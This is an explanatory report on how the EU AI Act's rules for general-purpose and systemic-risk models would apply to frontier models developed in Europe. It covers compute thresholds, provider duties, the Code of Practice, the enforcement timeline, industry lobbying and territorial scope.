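# Would the EU AI Act have blocked frontier AI models had they been developed in Europe?

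## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), known as the AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, with stricter obligations for riskier uses. A separate part, Chapter V, concerns the models inside those products and matters most for frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world when they are released.

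Most frontier models have come from companies in the United States and China. Whether the Act would have blocked them if European companies had built them depends first on what Chapter V requires companies to do, and by when.

### Which models and companies the rules cover

According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

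The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give companies a numerical test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps of training) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission, the Union's executive, chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The test is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 can still qualify. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the Court of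 Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Frontier models exceed 10^23 FLOP by a factor of a hundred or more, so the exact threshold does not matter for them.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include offering the model through a programming interface, a public repository, a cloud service, a website chatbot or a phone app. The Commission also counts a model that never leaves the company if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights in the Union.

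Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Very few fine-tuning projects use anywhere near that much, so a European firm that builds on an American or Chinese model will rarely have the duties described below.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

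Chapter V has two tiers, and the stricter one applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the Act, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or public security, that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and it can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still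 sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

A rough estimate needs only two figures. For a standard "dense" language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or fragment of a word), the European Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, every parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication, one addition) and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it.

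Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is nearly four times the threshold. The Commission allows such estimates an error of 30 per cent, but even a figure that much lower, about 2.7 × 10^25, would be well above the threshold. By the same calculation, the model crossed the threshold after roughly 4.1 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the way through the training run.

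When counting a model's training computation, providers must include what they used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs they used to train a smaller one. A capable model can therefore have a low official count, which is one reason the power to designate models below the threshold matters.

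A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not belong in the tier. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards, because the European Commission treats them as a way of meeting the duties. A better argument is that the model is no longer among the "most advanced". The Commission accepts that the level of capability this phrase refers to will rise over time, whereas the 10^25 threshold stays the same until it is amended. A European company that trained a model at, say, 2 × 10^25 FLOP several years after its rivals had passed that scale might have a fair case, but a company at the frontier would not.

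### The duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out in full:

- It must write technical documentation covering how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, keep it up to date, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- It must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
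- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the notices with which rightholders reserve their works.
- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, and those based outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and makes its parameters public is exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative, but must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so publishing a frontier model's parameters does not release its provider from any of these duties.

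For that upper tier, Articles 52 and 55 add five more duties. The duty to notify appears on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, and the other four are in the unofficial copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model's passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it deliberately to find its weaknesses.
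- It must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using the model.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

Because companies plan and reserve computing capacity in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Meta would have been expected to notify the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B before that model's main training run. The provider does not have to wait for an answer before it trains or releases the model, because Chapter V does not require a licence. The Act's duties can still delay a launch indirectly, since a company that releases a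 model without having done the required work is breaking the law.

The articles are brief, and Article 55 covers model evaluation in a single sentence. Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company maintains a Framework for deciding which systemic risks it will accept and sends the AI Office a Model Report on each model.

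Signing the Code is optional, but companies have reasons to do so. The European Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that declines must explain how else it meets the law, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Act does not necessarily forbid a release that would breach a commitment in the Code, because the provider may have another adequate way to comply.

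### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

According to the European Commission's timetable, the obligations in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission can enforce them, including through fines, only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer deadline.

| Model first placed on the EU market | Provider must comply | Commission can enforce |
|---|---|---|
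| Before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 | Once that deadline has passed |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | From release | From 2 August 2026 |
| From 2 August 2026 | From release | From release |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the main training run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model. Updated versions of a model from before August 2025 therefore share its 2027 deadline. Providers of these older models also do not have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they disclose and justify where they fall short of the requirements.

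The Commission also made allowances for newcomers. It invited any company that expected trouble complying in August 2025 to come forward with a plan. It promised particular consideration to companies placing a model with systemic risk on the market for the first time, in order "to allow a timely placing on the market". This would have included a European start-up reaching the frontier for the first time. The promise is not binding, but it suggests that the Commission was not looking to turn new entrants away.

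The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, in areas such as employment and medical devices, which now start in December 2027 or August 2028 instead of August 2026 or August 2027. It did not postpone the rules for frontier models. The adopted text leaves unchanged the classification rules in Articles 51 and 52, the duties in Articles 53 to 55, the article on fines and the three dates above.

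Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, giving it general validity across the Union. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that such codes have limited legal effect. This makes the Code's voluntary status firmer, as the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most systems that a provider builds on its own model, so a company with a frontier model and a chatbot built on it will generally answer to one authority for both.

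Since 2 December 2026, the amendments have also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. It could apply to a chatbot with an image generator. However, the ban applies to the product, and a provider can avoid it by adding safeguards.

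### What "blocked" could mean

People who ask whether the Act would have blocked a model may mean any of four outcomes. The rules block a release if they forbid it, delay it if they make it happen later, and restrict it if they cause the model to reach fewer users or arrive in a weaker form. They deter a release if the company could have complied but chooses not to release or build the model because of the rules.

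These outcomes are not always easy to tell apart. A duty to finish a document before launch delays the model, and would block it only if the company could not write the document at all. A duty to reduce a risk to an acceptable level is more serious, because the company may not know how to do it. A company that cannot safely publish a model's parameters may still be able to offer the model through an interface it controls, which would restrict the model without blocking it.

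Each outcome also requires its own kind of evidence. Whether the Act forbids a release can mostly be determined by reading it. Establishing delay requires launch dates that show a gap, and evidence that the AI Act caused it rather than data protection or competition law. Delay should be measured against what the company would have done anyway. If it would have spent two months testing the model regardless, a legal duty to run the same tests adds no delay. Deterrence is the hardest to establish, because a company that never trains a model has nothing to announce, and the firms best placed to report the effect often have an interest in lighter rules.

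The question is also ambiguous about time. If it is read literally, the answer is plainly no for the releases people most often have in mind. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the Act was not yet in force, and Chapter V would not apply for another year. A French or German company releasing the same model that day would have had no duties under that chapter, and would now have until August 2027 to comply.

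A more interesting question is how today's rules would have treated an earlier model such as Llama. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but in 2024 methods for testing dangerous capabilities were much less developed than they are in 2026, and the Code of Practice did not exist. Holding a 2024 model to 2026 testing standards would therefore make the Act look stricter than it would have been. It is fairer to apply the current legal duties but interpret "state of the art" as of the model's release date.

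The alternative is to look at what has happened since August 2025, when the duties began to apply to new models. This avoids imagining hypothetical rules and shows how companies behave under actual ones. However, most of those companies are not European, and the Commission could not enforce the duties for the first twelve months. A smooth launch in, say, March 2026 is good evidence that the provider did not consider the duties prohibitive. It is much weaker evidence of how the Commission would respond to a release it considered unlawful, since by early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

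## Three answers to the question and who gives them

Executives, governments and campaigners have argued since 2023 about how the AI Act would affect frontier models, and for much of that time the Act was still a draft. They give three broad answers. Some hold that the rules would have blocked European frontier models or badly delayed them. Others think frontier companies already do most of what the rules require, so the releases would have gone ahead much as they did. A third group, between these two, thinks some models would have been released differently, for example to vetted users before the general public.

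### Blocked or badly delayed

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, gave the bluntest warning. On 24 May 2023 he told journalists that the draft Act "would be overregulating". He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations" in Europe. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, answered that legislators would not be "blackmailed", as The Decoder (2023) reported. Two days after his warning, Altman tweeted that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. His original warning is weak evidence about the Act as adopted, because it was conditional and he had heard that legislators were going to pull the draft back.

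A month later more than 150 people, most of them European executives and investors, signed an open letter headed *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023). They included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Carrefour and the three founders of Mistral AI, the French start-up that became Europe's best-known developer of language models. They objected to the version of the Act that the European Parliament had just adopted, which would have regulated "foundation models", the usual term at the time for general-purpose models, whatever people used them for. The signatories mainly predicted that the Act would deter companies and investors. They expected disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and warned that innovative companies could move abroad and investors could withdraw their money from European models.

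The signatories accepted some regulation, and listed safety testing before the introduction of new models among the "requirements that must be enforced". They opposed a detailed compliance regime fixed in law. They wanted broad principles that an expert body at EU level would apply and quickly adapt. The final rules for general-purpose models are fairly close to this, with short articles, an AI Office and a Code of Practice that the Office reviews at least every two years. The main difference is that the principles are binding and a company can be fined for breaking them.

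In November 2023, during the last negotiations on the Act, Italy, France and Germany proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models in an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Each developer would have to publish a model card giving, for example, the number of parameters, the intended uses, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the model to find weaknesses). No sanctions would apply at first. Legislators could add them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the breaches. The three governments also rejected a stricter tier for the most powerful models.

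They reasoned that the risks lie in the uses of AI, not in the technology itself. Under their approach, the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it (Fortune, 2023). Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made the same argument in a statement that the software developer Willison (2023) reposted. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. He compared language models to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. Governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, he argued, not by regulating C.

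The comparison works well for a model that only does what a skilled user could have done anyway, but less well for one that supplies expertise its user lacks, because the danger then comes partly from the model's own capabilities. The legislators who wrote the final Act also treated capabilities as a source of danger, since they defined systemic risk by what a model can do.

Both the governments and the companies had commercial reasons for their position. Fortune reported that Germany was championing Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer funded by companies such as SAP and Bosch, and that Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, ran its lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, described lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should cover only applications. The German cabinet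 also invited the company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, to its retreat in August 2023. These commercial motives don't make the argument wrong, but the lobbying does show that the two European companies most exposed to the rules thought them worth a serious fight.

The fight changed the text. The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Four days later Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it, saying recent changes were likely to prevent overregulation in certain areas. In January 2024 Andrulis called the Act "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", though he still expected hefty compliance costs (Clark, 2024). Mensch has also softened, describing the rules in MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* as possibly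 premature and too focused on technology, but not as Europe's biggest problem.

The dispute resumed in 2025 over how the Commission would put the Act into practice. According to the compliance-software company Dastra, the Code of Practice was due on 2 May but had still not appeared at the start of July, a month before the duties for general-purpose models were to begin. On 3 July the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published an open letter called "Stop the Clock", which asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Mensch signed it, as did Robin Rombach of the German image-model company Black Forest Labs and the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) put the number of business leaders who signed at over 45.

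The Commission refused the next day. Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier: "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." Mistral and Black Forest Labs had reasonably complained about the missing Code, but their complaint became much weaker within a week, when the Code came out on 10 July. Both companies signed it.

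Meta, by contrast, announced on 18 July that it would not sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* also quotes his prediction that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Axios' *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime* (2025) reports that the European office of CCIA, a technology trade association, called the burden "disproportionate". These are objections to the Code, and a company can comply with the Act without signing it.

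Calls for a pause continued into the 2026 negotiations over the Digital Omnibus. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked EU legislators to suspend the whole framework, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. The legislators postponed only the rules for high-risk systems.

Many of these objections were therefore aimed at texts that later changed:

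| Objection | Target | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Draft Act | Negotiators agreed a different text in December 2023 |
| Executives' letter, June 2023 | Parliament's version of the Act | The final Act reserves the risk duties for the most capable models |
| Italy, France and Germany, November 2023 | Binding, two-tier rules for models | Negotiators weakened the rules but kept the tiers and the fines |
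| EU AI Champions Initiative, July 2025 | The adopted Act, with no Code yet available | The Code appeared a week later and the duties began on time |
| Meta, July 2025 | The final Code | The Code remains in use and voluntary |

What survives the changes is an argument about uncertainty and cost, and it has three premises.

The Act's standards are vague. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* noted when the Code came out that the Act tells providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without specifying how, which can leave a company unsure whether it is complying. In 2023, Aleph Alpha made a similar complaint about undefined legal terms and feared they would hurt smaller providers most.

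Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, when the power took effect, that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of €500 million is €15 million, so for any company with a smaller turnover, the maximum is the fixed sum. A start-up with revenues of €50 million could in principle be fined up to 30 per cent of a year's turnover, ten times the maximum share for a giant like Google.

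Much of the cost is also fixed, because a company needs people to write the documentation, run the evaluations and deal with the AI Office whether it has a hundred employees or a hundred thousand. Andrulis warned that the Act could divert founders' energy from innovation to compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024).

If all three premises hold, a cautious European start-up might delay a release until its lawyers were satisfied, or never train the model, even though the Act did not forbid it. The Code makes the first premise weaker than it was in 2023 because it describes one accepted way to comply, but it does much less to reduce fixed costs.

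### Work that frontier companies already do

The Commission answers its critics by saying that the industry helped write the rules. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, called the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and promised signatories a "clear, collaborative route to compliance", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

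The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Their examples of these providers' models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had published their own safety policies before the duties began.

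Two of those companies gave this as a reason for signing. OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that the Code reinforced measures the company already had. In 2023 it had published its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. It also brought in outside experts to attack its models and released "system cards" describing what it had tested. Anthropic said that the frameworks required by the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. For such companies, the extra work is mostly adapting their existing documents and sending them to the AI Office.

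More recent events also fit this answer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators for frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, noted that Europe had put much of what Amodei wanted into law a year earlier. A company that asks for such rules presumably expects to be able to release models under them.

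The list of signatories is the other main piece of evidence. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that the Commission announced about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Mistral from Europe. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

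xAI chose to sign the safety chapter, which contains the demands most likely to hold up a release. In The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it was signing because it "supports AI safety". xAI would have had little reason to choose that chapter if it had expected the chapter to block its models.

Signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, however. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office would treat new signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. Since companies that stay out face closer questioning, signing was often the easier option, even for a company that disliked the rules. Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that "steps that slow approvals" and requirements exposing trade secrets could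 chill the development and deployment of models in Europe.

Companies were also not yet doing everything in the Code. Providers must by default consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that no company's framework covered all four comprehensively when the Code appeared. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Both companies would have had to add a risk category, though adding one to an existing testing programme is less work than starting a programme.

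The most serious weakness of this answer is that nearly all its evidence comes from large American companies. A European newcomer might have no safety team and no earlier framework to adapt. OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it asked the EU to make compliance as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses. The chairs also worried that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, a European company well behind the frontier could face duties that the chairs designed for a handful of leading companies. The Code does allow simplified compliance for small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, where proportionate.

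### Released in a different form

No company or government has campaigned for the third answer as others have for the first two. It is best understood as an inference from how the Code works. A provider that finds a model's risks unacceptable is supposed to add safeguards and assess the model again. Safeguards can include refusing certain requests or limiting who may use the model, so a failed assessment would probably lead to a restricted release.

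The Code's drafters favoured narrow restrictions over broad ones. In biology, for example, they wanted methods that reduce the risk of biological weapons without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medicine. A European company following this advice might have blocked some biological knowledge in its public model and given vetted laboratories access to the full version.

Events outside the Act show that staged access is realistic. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that the EU has been negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their most capable cybersecurity models, so the companies were already deciding who could use such models first. This makes the third answer more plausible as a description of how dangerous models reach the market, but it also makes the Act's contribution harder to identify, because the rules have not restricted anything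 if a company would have started with vetted users anyway.

How much a restriction matters also depends on how a company sells its model. A company that sells access through its own interface can screen customers and change its safeguards later. Neither is easy for a company whose customers choose it because they can download the model and run it themselves, so a release limited to vetted users might be close to a block for that company.

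### Those who want the rules to stop more

Some critics of the Act agree that it would have let most frontier models through and consider this a defect. In December 2023, days after the political agreement, an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) called self-regulation of foundation models "both inefficient and dangerous". It argued for mandatory safety standards for all foundation models, including cybersecurity and red-teaming against illegal content. The final Act requires cybersecurity and adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk.

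In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the Act objected to a draft of the Code. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they wrote that the draft made it voluntary for the most powerful providers to assess and reduce various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which "was never the intention" of the agreement. The final Code did not fully settle the matter, since its four default risks do not include fundamental rights as a category. On this view, the Act requires more than the Code does, which is the reverse of Meta's complaint.

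Campaigners also opposed any pause. The digital-rights network EDRi was among 52 experts, academics and organisations that wrote to the Commission on 9 July 2025 to oppose delaying or reopening the Act (EDRi, *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure*, 2025). In November 2026, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

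The Code's chairs had a more practical concern, that the AI Office might not have enough skilled people. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also recommended that the Office recruit like the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which pays technical experts far more than usual government salaries. An authority short of experts may struggle to tell a sound safety case from a poor one, and would then be unlikely to stop a release even with good reason.

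### Four points of disagreement

Much of the dispute is about predictions nobody can check directly, such as what an investor would have done in 2023. But the three answers also depend on four narrower questions that the law and the record can help settle.

The executives who warned in 2023 that companies would leave Europe assumed that leaving would reduce those companies' duties under the Act. It would if the Act put heavier duties on European developers than on foreign ones, or if a company gave up its European customers, as Altman briefly suggested OpenAI might. But if the duties apply to any model sold in Europe, wherever it was developed, a French company and a Californian one face the same rules, and the Act is a poor explanation for why one country has frontier models and another does not.

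Defenders and critics of the Act also disagree about paperwork. Defenders see documentation as something that competent developers produce in any case, and even the three governments that opposed binding rules wanted mandatory model cards. Critics point to the burden on small teams and, in Google's case, to trade secrets and departures from EU copyright law. The documentation rules would stop or delay a release only if a company could not produce the required documents in time or refused to disclose what they must contain. Delays caused by other laws are a separate matter. For example, a study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) linked slower launches to data protection rules.

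The three answers differ most over the risk test, the decision about whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under the Code, a provider makes this decision using criteria it set and justified in advance. Supporters of the second answer conclude that a responsible company will usually pass, though those who want stricter rules worry that a careless one will too. Supporters of the first answer worry that the Commission may later reject criteria a company applied in good faith. The third answer depends on whether a company that fails the test can fix the problem by limiting access or adding safeguards.

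The last is what the Commission can and will do if it disagrees with a provider. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. These powers could deter a company even if the Commission never used them, which is why critics of the Act give them so much weight. The Act's defenders expect the Commission to ask questions and negotiate first. In autumn 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reported.

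## Whether it matters that a model is developed in the EU

A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco but kept its European customers would still have all its duties under Chapter V of the EU AI Act. Article 2 covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model to the European market, wherever the company is based. The July 2026 amendments changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this rule.

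The Commission reads the rule the same way in its guidelines. The location of a company's headquarters or data centres is irrelevant. A Californian company that offers its model to customers in Lyon or Warsaw takes on the same documentation, copyright and risk duties as Mistral. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen told the Act's panel of scientific experts that the Commission had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

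Since August 2025, every new American frontier model sold in Europe has come under the rules that a European one would have faced, so much of the difference implied by the original question disappears. If the Act allowed OpenAI to release a model in Europe in the spring of 2026, it would also have allowed a French company to release the same model with the same tests and paperwork. The French company might still have failed, but the reason would have been a lack of money, safety staff or experience.

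The same duties can still be harder on a European company. An American developer that finds them burdensome can launch at home first and enter Europe later. A European start-up is likely to find many of its first customers at home, so it is less free to delay its European launch. It is therefore more plausible that the duties would deter European companies, even though the law treats them no worse.

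### What location does change

Foreign companies have one duty that European ones do not, which is to appoint a representative in the Union before they start selling a model there. The burden is small because specialist firms offer the service. Mätzler, who works at one such firm, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests, sent in August 2026, show that the AI Office expects companies to have appointed a representative.

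Location may matter more once there is a dispute. European authorities can reach a French developer's offices, staff and money, but a foreign developer that only publishes its parameters online may have little in the EU to lose. American companies may also have political support. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A European developer could not count on Washington to apply pressure on its behalf, though its own government might support it, as happened with Aleph Alpha and Mistral in 2023.

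Any developer can avoid the duties that come with selling in Europe by explicitly keeping its model out of the European market. Suppose an American company supplies its model to a Brazilian software firm, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once the app is on sale there. The American company is then the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer, unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". In that case, the Brazilian firm becomes the model's provider.

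The Brazilian firm would then have to document the model's training process and summarise its training data without having had access to either. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the firm would also have to assess its systemic risks. Few firms could do this without the developer's help, so an explicit exclusion would probably keep most products built on the model out of Europe, even if no authority had banned it.

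A European company could also choose not to sell its model in the EU. A French company, for example, could train a frontier model near Paris, sell it only in North America and Asia, and bar its customers from using it in Europe. It would not have placed the model on the Union market, so its sales would not bring it under Chapter V. Even if the rules were strict enough to keep a model off the EU market, they would not by themselves have stopped a European company from building that model for export.

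Such a company would give up its home market, and European copyright and data protection law could still apply to the training itself. Its engineers would probably also use the model in their own work in France, and that use might bring the company back under the Act. For a model with systemic risk, the position is roughly this:

| Developer's location | Where it sells the model | Duties under Chapter V | EU representative |
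|---|---|---|---|
| France | Europe and elsewhere | Yes | Not needed |
| United States | Europe and elsewhere | Yes | Required |
| France | Only outside Europe, with European use excluded | None from sales, but its own use in France may count | Not needed |
| United States | Only outside Europe, with European use excluded | None from sales, but use in a European office may count | Required only if that use counts |

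### What the Act covers before release

If the Act applied to training as well as to sales, it could stop a model long before launch. Three provisions limit its reach:

- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Testing in real-world conditions does not qualify, and other EU laws continue to apply.
- **Article 2(6)** exempts models and systems that a developer has specifically built and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
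- **Article 3(63)** contains the exclusion for research and prototyping in the definition of a general-purpose model.

The Commission takes the view that Chapter V affects a laboratory before it launches a model, although these provisions alone suggest otherwise. In its guidelines, it expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from the start of the main training run, when a model's lifecycle begins. It also mentions more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. Only the smaller experimental runs before the main one fall outside the lifecycle.

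One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duties retrospectively, once a model is released. A company that abandoned a model after training it would then not be liable for skipping the risk assessments. If it released the model, however, it would have to show that it had been assessing the risks since training began. It would therefore need to do the assessments during training, even if the Commission could not act on a failure until later.

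The duty to notify the Commission can arise before the main training run. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing in Chapter V applies before release, although a lawyer could argue that sending a notice is not itself research, testing or development.

The Commission's broader view of the lifecycle is easier to challenge because it draws on recitals 114 and 115, while the exemption for development before release is in an article. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. According to the case law collected in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override one. The guidelines do not bind companies, so a provider could take this argument to court.

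Companies that signed the Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, are in a weaker position to object, at least politically, because they committed to assessing systemic risks during development as well as after launch.

### When a company uses its own model

AI companies often use their models long before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. A company could also keep its best model to itself indefinitely and use it to help design the next one. A 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act has no such provision, but Matteo Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that its general wording covers most internal use.

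He finds four possible routes into the Act, each with its own geographical condition:

- **Own use.** A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". A developer arguably does this when it gives an internal coding assistant to staff in Europe.
- **Commercial use.** A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Other EU rules define commercial activity broadly enough to include use in the supplier's own business.
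- **Deployers in Europe.** The Act covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems under their own authority, and a developer can be one of them.
- **Output in Europe.** The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the Union use their systems' output. A Californian company could meet this condition by running a research agent at home and sending the results to colleagues in Europe.

The own-use argument is the most convincing, because the Act's definition uses those words. Pistillo himself doubts whether the commercial-use argument fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market".

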